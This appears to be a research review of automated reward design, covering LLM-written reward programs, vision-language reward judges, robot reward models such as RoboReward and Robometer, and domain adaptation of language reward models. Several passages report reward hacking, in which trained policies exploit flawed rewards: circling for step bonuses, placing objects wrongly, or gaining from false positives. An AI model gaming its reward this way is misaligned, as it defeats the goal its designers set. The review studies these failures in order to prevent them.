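Bad reward programs are easy to miss when a search picks the best of hundreds, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested far fewer attempts. The study used 13 environments, nine of them small grid worlds in which an agent may have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The environments give a reward only at the end, so Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a program that added rewards along the way. In the one-shot condition, the researchers trained a policy on the first program that ran. In the refinement condition, they trained a policy briefly, gave the model the results with a warning about any apparent fault, and let it revise the program up to three times.

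| Environment | No added reward | One-shot program | After refinement | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |

*Average success rate in percent over 10 runs.*

In LavaGap, where the agent must cross a strip of lava through a gap, the policy already succeeded most of the time without help, and the extra rewards from the one-shot programs made it worse. DoorKey-8×8 is nearly impossible without help, so almost any sensible reward for picking up the key is an improvement. The average success rate there was 58.3%, but policies trained with some programs succeeded almost always and those trained with others almost never. When Wang and colleagues trained five policies on each of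 five programs, the choice of program accounted for about 96% of the variation in success, though this estimate is rough.

One of two recurring faults in the bad programs was reward flooding, in which small rewards for routine steps together outweigh the reward for finishing. A program for DoorKey-8×8 gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps in any direction earned a full point. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

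The other fault is misreading the environment's interface. Grid-world actions are numbered, and some programs used the wrong number for an action, so a reward meant for picking up a key might go to a different action. Others tried to read information that the environment doesn't provide. These mistakes are easier to prevent. When the prompt explained every action, observation and available variable, none of the programs that went on to training contained an invalid action number or an undocumented variable.

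#### Does refinement help once the prompt is complete?

The rise from 58.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8 can't be credited to refinement alone, because the refinement prompt also contained a general list of common faults that the one-shot prompt lacked. Wang and colleagues tested these effects separately. Refinement reached 68.6% when the prompt gave only the numerical results and a request to do better, and 87.6% when it also included the general list but no warning about the particular program. On KeyCorridor, the same two figures were 11.5% and 70.7%.

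They then gave both conditions the complete interface description and the list of faults, and repeated the comparison with three language models.

| Language model | Environment | One-shot program | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
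| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 |

*Average success rate in percent over 10 paired runs.*

Five of the six differences favoured refinement, but none was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. With only ten runs per comparison and such variable results, a real benefit could easily go undetected. A small Eureka-style search with the same number of language-model calls and training episodes, but without the warnings, did at least as well as refinement on average in both environments.

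The more useful lesson is probably that the interface description in the prompt, which somebody has to write for each environment, counts as task-specific supervision as much as a fitness function does. Haiku's one-shot results on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor were each about 21 points higher with the complete prompt than in the original experiment. These were separate experiments with noisy results, so I would rely on the direction of the difference rather than its exact size.

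The automatic warnings didn't transfer well either. One rule flags a program if the average reward is high while the success rate is low, which is a reasonable test in a grid world. But two running and hopping tasks don't define success, so their recorded success rate was always zero. The warning fired in every round, which led the model to remove parts of the reward that had been working. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that tracks whether the total reward is rising. This stopped the false alarms but brought no reliable improvement. For the hopping robot, training for longer on the environment's own reward worked far better than any generated program.

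These grid worlds come from MiniGrid, a public collection, so the language models may have been trained on its code or descriptions of it. Results could be worse in an environment that was not in their training data.

### A tactile hand and three hospital tasks

The interface problem is more serious in an environment with many variables. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied Eureka's method to a robot hand with touch sensors that must rotate an object without resting it on the palm. This environment had more than 70 variables, compared with about ten in Eureka's original examples, and the language models kept producing syntax errors and wrong data types. The researchers therefore put the name and type of every variable into the prompt. They also let the program scale the bonus for success and the penalty for failure, whereas Eureka had added a fixed bonus afterwards.

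With both the list of variables and the adjustable bonus and penalty, the best rewards from five different language models produced between 5.1 and 5.5 full rotations per attempt in simulation, compared with 4.9 for a carefully tuned human reward. The best rewards from three of the five models produced fewer than 0.2 rotations without the list of variables, and those from all five did without the adjustable bonus and penalty. Each result was the best of 100 programs, so bad luck alone doesn't explain the failures.

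The generated rewards used between 5 and 12 variables, while the human-written one used 66, so they are much easier to inspect. But people had put a good deal of work into the set-up. Field and colleagues settled on the wording of the task description only after simpler versions had proved unclear and more detailed ones had introduced human biases. The reward was used only in simulation, because it could use facts that a real hand can't sense, such as the object's exact position. To run on a real hand, a second policy learned to imitate the first from touch and joint positions alone.

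Medical researchers also lack a simulator. They can't try out 80 rewards on patients, so they have to learn from records of past treatment. *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of writing rewards for treating sepsis, setting ventilators and choosing the dose of dialysis. In the simplest, a language model received the task description and a list of available measurements and wrote the reward as a program in one pass.

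Xu and colleagues' own method, medR, gives the language model much more structure. The program must reward improvement in the patient's condition, give less weight to old measurements, and penalize intensive treatment. The language model chooses which measurements matter, and clinicians check the choice. To select a program without a simulator, Xu and colleagues measure its fitness by how closely its total reward tracks survival and organ function in the records, and by similar checks for outdated data and overtreatment.

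| Source of the reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written reward | −13.1 | −24.3 | −35.0 |
| One-pass code, GPT-5 | −28.7 | −22.0 | −39.9 |
| One-pass code, Qwen3-Max | −15.2 | −24.1 | −41.2 |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

*Estimated value of the resulting treatment policy; higher is better.*

Reward code that GPT-5 wrote in one pass did worse than medR on all three tasks, even though medR used GPT-4, a much older model. The one-pass code failed most clearly on sepsis. On ventilation, it did slightly better than the hand-written rewards. On dialysis, the uncertainty intervals overlap so widely that the ranking means little.

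All these values are estimates of how a policy would have performed, calculated from clinicians' treatment decisions. The estimates used a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. Under that reward, the clinicians' actual treatment scored −54.5 for sepsis, far below every policy in the table. The policies may be that much better than doctors, but it seems at least as likely that the reward leaves out something doctors care about. The comparison supports giving the language model more structure, but it doesn't establish that any of these rewards would be safe to use on patients.

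### Doing without a fitness function

#### Gran Turismo

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to measure. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked for a driver in a racing game that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They replaced the fitness function with a vision-language model. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward programs and the system trained drivers on five of them. GPT-4.1 then compared the drivers in pairs, using video and driving data, and the Bradley-Terry model turned its choices into a ranking. One of the researchers watched the top driver and wrote comments for the next round.

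The benchmark was GT Sophy, a superhuman driver that Sony had trained with a reward refined by experts. A new driver counted as valid only if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five copies of GT Sophy.

| Version of the search | Valid drivers | Drivers better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Model ranks drivers, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One program per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
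| Model ranks drivers, language model comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The second row approximates Text2Reward. Ranking by the model seems to have helped a little, but the human comments mattered much more. Replacing them with comments from a language model reduced the number of valid drivers out of ten by seven, whereas dropping the ranking and the extra programs reduced it by two. A few comments from someone who knew what good racing looks like therefore largely made up for the missing measure.

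The model's choices were still fairly good. They matched the choices of people who knew the game in 74% of cases, while people agreed with one another in 79%. Ma and colleagues also tried to save computation by discarding, before any training, programs that disagreed with earlier choices. The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 comparisons to predict much better than chance and a complete search collected at most 40.

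The main experiment used one car on one track. With a new task description and the same settings, the system also produced a driver that raced in reverse and another that drifted through corners. Both came from a single run, and the researchers judged them by eye rather than measuring how well they drove. This is quite persuasive evidence that the method can move to a new goal with very little extra work.

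#### LEARN-Opt

Cardenoso and Caarls went further and removed the human comments too. In their system, LEARN-Opt, a language model generates the success measure three times, and a vote among the three versions selects the best reward program in each round.

The invented fitness functions worked, but unreliably. When the task was to make a four-legged ant run fast, the policies from ten searches averaged a speed of 6.27, below the 7.04 achieved with the simulator's own reward. The best policy reached 8.33. When Cardenoso and Caarls used a human-written fitness function in the same system, the average rose to 8.12 and the standard deviation across searches fell from 2.40 to 0.42. A good fitness function apparently improves a typical search far more than the best one.

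Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten searches and kept the best result, but they used the human-written measure to identify it. Someone without such a measure would have to rely on the invented measures again, or watch ten policies and choose. The system also needed a careful written description of each robot, which the researchers adapted from public documentation and the source code.

On the cabinet task, the best policy from a search kept the drawer open in 82% of recorded steps. When the researchers trained new policies on the finished rewards with different random seeds (the numbers that determine chance events in training), the best average was 52%. The results varied a lot, but they suggest that a search can select a reward program that happened to suit one training run and may do worse in others, even on the same task.

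#### Choosing between videos

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fitness function with a person's choices. GPT-4 writes six reward programs, the system trains a policy on each, and the person watches videos of the six policies and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then receives the programs behind those two policies, along with records of their training, and writes six more. Finding the best of six takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the other five takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing the overall winner adds four, for a total of 49.

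ICPL needs far fewer comparisons than methods that fit a reward model from scratch. With 49 comparisons, those methods failed on most of the same tasks, and with 15,000 they still generally trailed ICPL. The language model's training already covers much of what running or balancing involves, so the comparisons only have to correct the reward functions it writes. Yu and colleagues also report results close to Eureka's.

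In these benchmark tests, however, a program replaced the person and picked the videos with the highest and lowest task scores. The tests therefore still used the fitness function, although GPT-4 received only the choices, not the scores. A real viewer makes mistakes and may struggle to rank six robots that all fall over. Yu and colleagues also ran trials with people and report that the method still worked. When the goal was for a humanoid to "jump like a real human", which has no obvious formula, human choices led to a policy that bent both legs and jumped stably.

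Ma, Liang and colleagues had tried something similar with Eureka. Instead of relying on the automatic report, they had a person describe in everyday language how a running humanoid should change its gait. Most of the 20 students who compared videos preferred the result to Eureka's original runner, even though it was a bit slower. The fitness function had been speed, which evidently left out part of what people wanted.

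### Language models as judges of behaviour

A language model can also supply judgements from which a neural network learns the reward. Cardenoso and Caarls describe two such systems from 2024. LLM4PG translates the numbers recorded during an attempt into ordinary language and has a language model choose the better of two attempts. RL-VLM-F gives a vision-language model a written goal and two images, and the model picks the image closer to the goal. Both systems then fit a reward model to these choices, much as Christiano and colleagues did with human choices.

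With this approach, the same language model can compare attempts at a new task as soon as it has a description of the task, and nobody needs to name variables for a program to use. The reward model trained on its choices is still specific to one task. Like any other reward model, it can learn shortcuts, and it also inherits the language model's errors.

Those errors depend heavily on the information the judge is given. In the Gran Turismo experiment, GPT-4.1 agreed with human judges 71% of the time when it had only the driving data and 63% when it had only the video, even though the people judged from video. Most of its skill therefore came from labelled numbers that the game supplies. A system that works from images alone lacks those numbers, and in this experiment it would have had a considerably weaker judge.

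Xu and colleagues had a language model judge treatment decisions more directly. They gave it the full record of a patient's treatment, including whether the patient survived, and had it divide a fixed amount of credit or blame among the decisions. On ventilation, the resulting policy scored −20.7, better than every hand-written reward and both versions of one-pass code. On sepsis it scored −17.9, well behind the best hand-written reward. They argue that knowing the outcome biases the model, which tends to blame reasonable decisions if the patient died. The model was small, with 20 billion parameters, so a stronger one might do better.

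## Robot reward models trained across many tasks

A reward model can serve many tasks if the task itself is one of its inputs. Such a model takes a video of a robot arm and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and scores how far the arm has got with that task. If the instruction is changed to "put the plate in the rack", the same video should get a low score. Eureka has to search for a new reward program for each task, whereas these trained models are meant to be reused unchanged.

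*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use pre-trained models to judge robots' performance. These methods can output a probability of success, a percentage of progress or a choice between two attempts.

### Prompting a general-purpose model

Zero-shot methods need the least data, since the model gets no examples or labels from the new task. GVL (Generative Value Learning) gives a vision-language model the frames of a video in random order and asks it to estimate how complete the task is in each one. The frames are shuffled because the model could simply return rising numbers if it saw them in order. TOPReward gives the model the whole video, asks whether the video shows the task being completed, and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward.

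Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested both methods alongside their own reward model, Robometer. They collected failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same tasks and checked whether the final scores put them in the right order. Their measure was Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A perfect ranking has a τ of 1, and random scores have a τ of about 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. GVL scored 0.19 using GPT-5 mini, and TOPReward scored 0.13 using Qwen3-VL-8B, so they ordered roughly 60% and 57% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

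*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes such scores as a semantic prior, not a calibrated measure of progress. The model can roughly recognize a finished task, but its scores often need rescaling or a threshold before they can serve as rewards. Rescaling can hide whether the robot succeeded. When each video's TOPReward scores are stretched to run from 0 to 1, most videos end near 1 either way, so Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues compared the raw scores.

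### RoboReward and its invented failures

Training a vision-language model specifically to give rewards requires examples of failure, but large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues created failure examples from successful demonstrations.

Lee and colleagues kept the same video and changed the instruction. One language model described the video in detail, and others proposed instructions that the robot in the video fulfilled only partly or not at all. If the robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, "place pepper in the shelf" earns partial credit because the robot did move the pepper, while "clean the pot on the stove" earns none. Another model checked each result and discarded doubtful ones. They also cut successful videos short, so that the videos end before the robot finishes the task.

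Every example has a grade from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Lee and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-VL with four and eight billion parameters on 45,072 examples, including real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people grade robot policies. The test set has 2,831 hand-checked examples, and none of its task descriptions appear in the training set.

The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error of the 22 models they tested, at 0.67 of a grade. GPT-5 mini came second at 0.69, ahead of the much larger GPT-5 at 0.81. GPT-5 mini therefore graded attempts fairly well here, though it had ranked them poorly under GVL. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues attribute such results to the simpler test, which has only five grades, based only on the end of each attempt.

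No model did well on every dataset. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one of the source datasets and 1.37 on another. RoboReward's larger model was off by 1.39 grades on a dataset from a two-armed robot, enough to confuse near completion with minimal progress in some cases. A model's average error over many robots is therefore a poor guide to its error on any one robot.

Training without the invented failures raised the smaller model's error from 0.85 to 1.45, though its error on the RoboArena examples stayed at about 0.80. RoboArena uses a single type of robot, and the model apparently did not learn from its real failures to recognise failure on other robots. But many of the other test examples came from the same relabelling and cutting procedure as the training examples, so part of the improvement from the invented failures may come from familiarity with that procedure.

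Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks in settings new to the reward model. The robot started from a policy that rarely succeeded and received one reward at the end of each attempt.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Human judge | 75 | 90 |

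*Success rate in percent over 20 trials.*

RoboReward produced 64% of the improvement that human rewards did on the first task and 88% on the second. These shares are rough because each policy had only 20 trials, so the gap between 50% and 75% success is only five trials. But the difference from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model Google trained for robotics, is large enough to take seriously. The trained reward model clearly transferred to both tasks, with some loss.

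### How Robometer learns from comparisons

Relabelled and shortened successes still don't look much like real failures, such as a robot fumbling a cup. Real failures are common in robot learning but hard to grade. If a robot lifts the cup, drops it, lifts it again and runs out of time, it isn't obvious what progress score each moment deserves. Judging that a successful attempt was better is much easier, and Robometer uses such comparisons to learn from failures that nobody has graded.

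Its training data contain just over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. They include demonstrations, simulated attempts, videos of people doing household tasks, and failures. The backbone is the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference

For the progress loss, the target for frame t of a successful video with T frames is t/T, so the middle frame counts as half done. The model predicts probabilities for ten levels of progress, and its score is the average of those levels weighted by their probabilities. For the success loss, the target is 1 once the task is complete and 0 before. People who steer robots often keep recording after they have finished, so Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues spent about two minutes per data source watching ten videos to estimate when the task really ended.

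For the preference loss, the model receives two videos and one instruction and predicts which attempt is better. The loss is −log P, where P is the probability that it gives to the correct answer. The pairs come from three procedures, none of which needs new human comparisons:

- **Different quality.** Both videos have the same instruction, but one attempt went better, for example because it succeeded and the other failed.
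- **Different tasks.** Each video shows a robot doing a different task. The instruction matches one of them, and the other gets a progress target of zero.
- **Rewinding.** A successful video plays forward, and an altered copy runs partly or wholly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work. The copy loses the comparison and gets falling progress targets.

Every video is reduced to eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality. In half of the different-task pairs, both videos come from the same dataset, so the model can't rely on the look of a particular laboratory.

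### Robometer's results on unseen scenes

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues built a test from scenes at three universities that were not in the training data of any model they compared. They report 976 trajectories from six embodiments, including human hands, but an appendix table lists only 571 trajectories and five types of robot. Three of the six embodiments were absent from Robometer's training data.

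| Reward model | Trajectories in reward training | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC-8B | 300,000 | 0.08 |
| TOPReward | none | 0.13 |
| GVL | none | 0.19 |
| Robo-Dopamine-8B | 100,000 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward-8B | 45,000 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward-4B | 45,000 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 45,000 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | 1,000,000 | 0.64 |

The paper's text gives Robometer's score as 0.66, but two of its tables give 0.64. If there were no ties, 0.64 would mean that 82% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 75% for the better RoboReward model. The comparison may be a little unfair to RoboReward, because it has only five grades and so probably produces more ties, which add nothing to the score. Robo-Dopamine normally receives a picture of the finished task but did not get one here.

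The table also allows a rough comparison of the effects of training method and data. RoboReward-4B and Robometer use backbones of the same family and size. With the same 45,000 trajectories, Robometer's method raised τ by 0.05, and the larger collection added another 0.09. VLAC came last despite having 300,000 trajectories, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the results.

Robometer also worked as a reward for a real robot, which had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table in a cluttered scene. Before reinforcement learning, the robot's general-purpose policy, π0, succeeded 20% of the time. After at most 45 minutes of training with Robometer's rewards, it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 55% with RoboReward's. Both reward models were also used to detect success and end the attempt. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong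 object, which ended the attempt early and trained the robot to repeat the mistake.

On a two-step task, in which the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each result again comes from 20 trials. During training, people only had to put the objects back after each attempt and did not have to judge the attempts themselves.

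### What the transfer depended on

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues removed parts of the training to find out which ones mattered. They did this with the full data and in a smaller simulated experiment, which trained reward models on some tasks from LIBERO, a robot benchmark, and tested them on others.

| Version | Unseen LIBERO tasks | Unseen real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
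| With preferences, no failed attempts | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| With preferences and failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Same objectives, different network | −0.14 | 0.01 |

*Kendall's τ; the last version replaces the pre-trained vision-language backbone.*

Preferences made the largest difference on the real scenes, even when all the videos came from successful demonstrations and the worse video in each pair was either rewound or from another task. Adding real and simulated failures raised τ from 0.54 to 0.64. Removing only the rewound videos from the full training lowered τ to 0.48, and removing the different-task pairs instead lowered it to 0.56.

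Full training doubled τ compared with progress labels alone, but it raised the correlation between Robometer's score and elapsed time in successful videos only from 0.93 to 0.94. Testing only on successful videos would have missed the improvement, because a model can learn that scores should rise during a demonstration without learning to recognise a failure.

Robometer predicts a preference by reading both videos together. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues instead scored each video separately and used the Bradley-Terry formula, τ dropped from 0.64 to about 0.33. They suggest that separate scores depend more on keeping a consistent scale across examples, the same weakness that affects language reward models across prompts.

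The result of 0.01 supports the argument that broad prior knowledge makes rewards transfer, but the experiment can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of model size, because the replacement network had only 500 million parameters, about an eighth of the size of Robometer's backbone. The replacement still received features from a pre-trained image model and a pre-trained sentence model, but it lacked a large model that had already learned to connect images with language. Its score at chance after training on a million trajectories is strong evidence that robot data alone were not enough for this design.

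### How much target data still help

Robometer did less well on RoboFAC, a collection of about 11,000 robot failures and corrections from 16 tasks and 53 scenes. Before it was trained on RoboFAC, its τ was 0.436. Fine-tuning raised τ to 0.802, and the share of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties, rose from about 72% to 90%. Training only a small set of added parameters, which takes a single graphics processor, raised τ to 0.786.

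Fine-tuning on labelled examples from the domain closed more than half of the gap between the unchanged model and a perfect ranking. This is evidence that a general reward model still needs supervision from the target domain. But the broad training was just as necessary. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues fine-tuned the original Qwen3-VL on RoboFAC in the same way, it reached only 0.102, well below what Robometer scored without any RoboFAC data. Training on the million trajectories seems to have given Robometer a general skill that a much smaller set of target examples could then improve.

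Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) found in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* that even a handful of examples can help. They tested reward models on four simulated tasks from MetaWorld, a collection of tabletop exercises for a robot arm. Policies trained on the simulator's true reward peaked at success rates of roughly 60–80%. Those trained with RoboReward never achieved meaningful success, and most other zero-shot methods did little better. RoboReward was trained on videos of real robots, so the simulated images may have been part of the problem.

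Gumbsch and colleagues mainly blame reward hacking caused by false positives, or rewards for unsuccessful attempts. In one task, a robot arm has to put a can in the right place. With the original instruction, the model labeled 26% of the clips of the unfinished task as successes.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, changes only the wording of the instruction. A person or a script supplies three to ten demonstrations, with a label for whether the task is complete at each moment. A second vision-language model reads the current instruction and some of the errors it caused, and proposes a new wording. The system keeps the new wording if it scores higher on

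(share of unfinished clips judged correctly) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips judged correctly)

and repeats this 100 times. The small weight reflects the view that a false reward does more harm than a missed one. For the can, false positives fell from 26% to zero, while the share of true successes that the model recognised fell from 100% to 69%. Both figures come from the demonstrations used to choose the wording, so errors on new attempts are probably more common.

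Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40 percentage points in MetaWorld. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, it did about as well as a hand-written success test. The instructions it chose were sometimes odd, such as one that described a blue stick as red, apparently because the model perceived it that way. Such an instruction corrects one model's errors on one task, so there is little reason to expect it to help another model.

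### Other designs

Developers have tried several other ways to measure progress. VLAC compares two frames and estimates whether the robot has moved closer to completing the task or further from it. Robo-Dopamine also compares states, but somebody normally has to supply a picture of the goal for each task. *Dream2Reward* (2026) points out that most of these systems depend on labels, comparisons, failures or constructed negative examples, and proposes learning from successful demonstrations alone.

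In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three separate reward models on videos from 24 sources. One estimates progress, one detects completion, and one predicts which of two frames is closer to the goal. The training labels all come from a frame's position in a demonstration. The researchers then used several reward models to improve the same policy on tasks in ManiSkill3, a simulator not among the 24 sources.

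| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6 |
| TOPReward | 51.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 53.4 |
| Robometer-4B | 57.4 |
| Large Reward Model, progress | 58.9 |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7 |

*Percent, averaged over five evaluations of one trained policy per reward.*

Two of the rewards made the policy worse. The difference between Robometer and the new progress model is too small to be good evidence that either is better, because results varied by one to three points between evaluations and each reward had only one training run. Robometer had an advantage, since its training data included more than 70,000 trajectories from the ManiSkill simulator. Adding the three Large Reward Models' scores gave 55.3%, no better than the starting policy.

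In experiments with real robots, Wu and colleagues used progress scores to decide which recorded attempts a policy should imitate. Their model raised success on all four tasks, including from 47% to 62% on opening a drawer. The same backbone without reward training raised success on pulling a tissue from a box from 8% to 95%, more than the trained model's 88%, but lowered success on the drawer to 18%. In these tests, reward training mainly made the results more dependable across tasks.

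Robometer beats RoboReward in both papers' policy experiments, but the papers' other results are hard to combine. Zhang, Wu and colleagues explain that tests of time order, ranking and policy improvement measure different things, and that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully. They also criticise the common practice of using elapsed time as the label for progress. Such a label records progress during the ten seconds a robot spends searching for a cup, even though the robot has made none.

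### Setbacks, wrong objects and hidden views

Liang, Lin and colleagues checked for this problem in an independent test from November 2026. They collected 1,117 videos of robot policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of robot. Annotators marked each moment when the robot fulfilled part of the instruction or undid it. The researchers then tested whether 27 evaluators recognised these gains and setbacks.

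| Evaluator | Rises recognised | Falls recognised | Reported falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 26 | 4 | 21 |
| TOPReward | 56 | 50 | 11 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 42 | 17 |
| Robometer-4B | 87 | 26 | 18 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 92 | 27 | 28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two frames | 92 | 36 | 33 |

*Percent.*

Robometer missed about three quarters of the falls in progress, and more than four fifths of the falls it reported had not happened. The published figures imply that about 90% of the changes were rises, so a rule that always answered "progress" would have been more accurate overall than any of the evaluators, though it would never have detected a setback such as a dropped cup.

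GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model with no special reward training, did best when the two kinds of change counted equally. The poor zero-shot results in the Robometer paper came from much older and smaller models, so they don't show the limit of prompting. A large general model may still be too slow or expensive to query throughout a robot's training.

The evaluators were much better at judging complete attempts. For Robometer, RoboReward and GPT-6.1 Sol, the highest-scored tenth of attempts contained about twice the usual share of full successes. That is good enough to select useful recordings from a large collection, but reinforcement learning needs a more accurate reward model because the policy can exploit the model's errors.

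Putting an object in the wrong place was especially hard to detect. Unlike a dropped cup, a cup placed neatly on the wrong shelf looks like success unless the model checks the instruction. Robometer, among the best specialised models at detecting these errors, recognised at most half of them. Liang, Lin and colleagues also cite the CriticHack experiment, in which training against a frozen reward model raised both the success rate and the number of attempts with the wrong object.

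The camera can also miss the decisive moment. None of the tested systems could report that the view showed too little, and most of those that compared two frames kept reporting progress even when the view contained no evidence at all. Extra cameras helped models with a separate input for each view.

### How new the new tasks are

The evidence for transfer comes almost entirely from robot arms handling everyday objects, usually on a table. RoboReward's test set excluded task descriptions that appeared in training, but its videos came from the same source datasets, so many of the robots, rooms and camera angles had also appeared in training. Robometer's test used new rooms, with tasks such as folding a towel, stirring a pot and putting bread in an oven, but its training data already contained pouring, sweeping, opening drawers and a great deal of picking up and putting down.

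Within this range, the type of robot seems to matter little. The per-robot results in the Robometer paper average 0.64 for the three unfamiliar robots and 0.65 for the test sets with familiar ones. Some of these sets have only about 30 trajectories, and the tasks differ between robots, so the similar averages are encouraging but imprecise.

The kind of task may matter more. In a separate test of failure detection, Robometer scored 0.94 out of 1 for moving a banana but 0.58 for folding a towel, where a failure is harder to see. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't detect contact forces or an insecure grip until the effect becomes visible. A task that depends on pressure, such as tightening a screw, would therefore differ from familiar tasks in a way that their test doesn't cover.

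Longer tasks cause another problem, because similar images can represent different amounts of progress. If a robot has to put away three cups, picking up the second looks much like picking up the first, and a model that works from eight frames may fail to track how many cups have been put away. Robometer could track progress through a coffee-making task with several steps when the instruction described the steps in detail. With a short instruction, its progress score stalled and sometimes fell, even though the robot was doing the job correctly.

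## Making language reward models work in new domains

In tests by Le and colleagues, moving a language reward model to a different preference dataset lowered its accuracy by an average of 5.22 points, and anchoring the model to its backbone recovered almost none of that loss. Other researchers have tried to recover it by using unlabelled text from the new domain or labels from a stronger model, by training on far more data beforehand, or by giving the reward model a written criterion, a few examples or a tool when it judges. These methods all cost less than collecting new human labels, though most still cost something.

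### Unlabelled text from the target domain

A reward model trained on English preference pairs may represent Korean answers so differently from English ones that the boundary it learned no longer separates good answers from bad. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, try to remove this difference with DIAL, a method that needs Korean prompts and answers but no Korean labels.

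DIAL adds two outputs to a language model. The reward head gives each answer a score, and the critic head gives it a number d that should come out differently for the two languages. There are two losses. The source loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the English pairs, and the domain loss compares the critic's numbers:

Domain loss = average of d over English texts − average of d over Korean texts

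The critic head learns to maximize the domain loss, under a limit on how steeply d can change. The maximum estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of representations would have to move to match the other. The language model then adjusts its representations to reduce the same loss. If this works, the representations of English and Korean answers end up in the same region, and a reward head fitted to English should work for both.

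Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two domains, and K limits how sharply the reward can differ between similar texts. The bound assumes that one true reward applies in both domains. Another risk is that the two clouds could overlap with good Korean answers on top of bad English ones, which the domain loss does nothing to prevent. Wu and Choudhury describe such a case in a toy task where the model has to pick the odd item out of five foods. If the source lists contain four fruits and a vegetable, and the target lists contain four vegetables and a fruit, the model could merge the two kinds of food and still learn "not fruit" as its reward. In the toy tests they ran, which used five food groups, DIAL did find the odd item in new groups, while a model trained only on the source did little better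 than chance.

They tested the method on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model in four settings.

| Change of domain | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Formal to noisy internet posts | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
| Ten safety examples to the full dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Fragments of arguments to whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

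*Accuracy in the first three rows, rank correlation with human grades in the last.*

Across languages, DIAL did as well as a reward model trained on labels in the target language. But the target texts were machine translations of posts from the same three Reddit forums, so the standard of a good answer stayed the same. The ten safety examples came from the same dataset as the target, so that result reflects learning from few labels more than adapting to a new domain.

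The essays are the hardest case and the most like a new task. DIAL's gain on them was small compared with the gain from target labels. GRM, a simpler method that also trains the reward model to generate text, reached a correlation of 0.562 without using any essays. DIAL was slightly ahead on another correlation measure (0.577 against 0.567), but the differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

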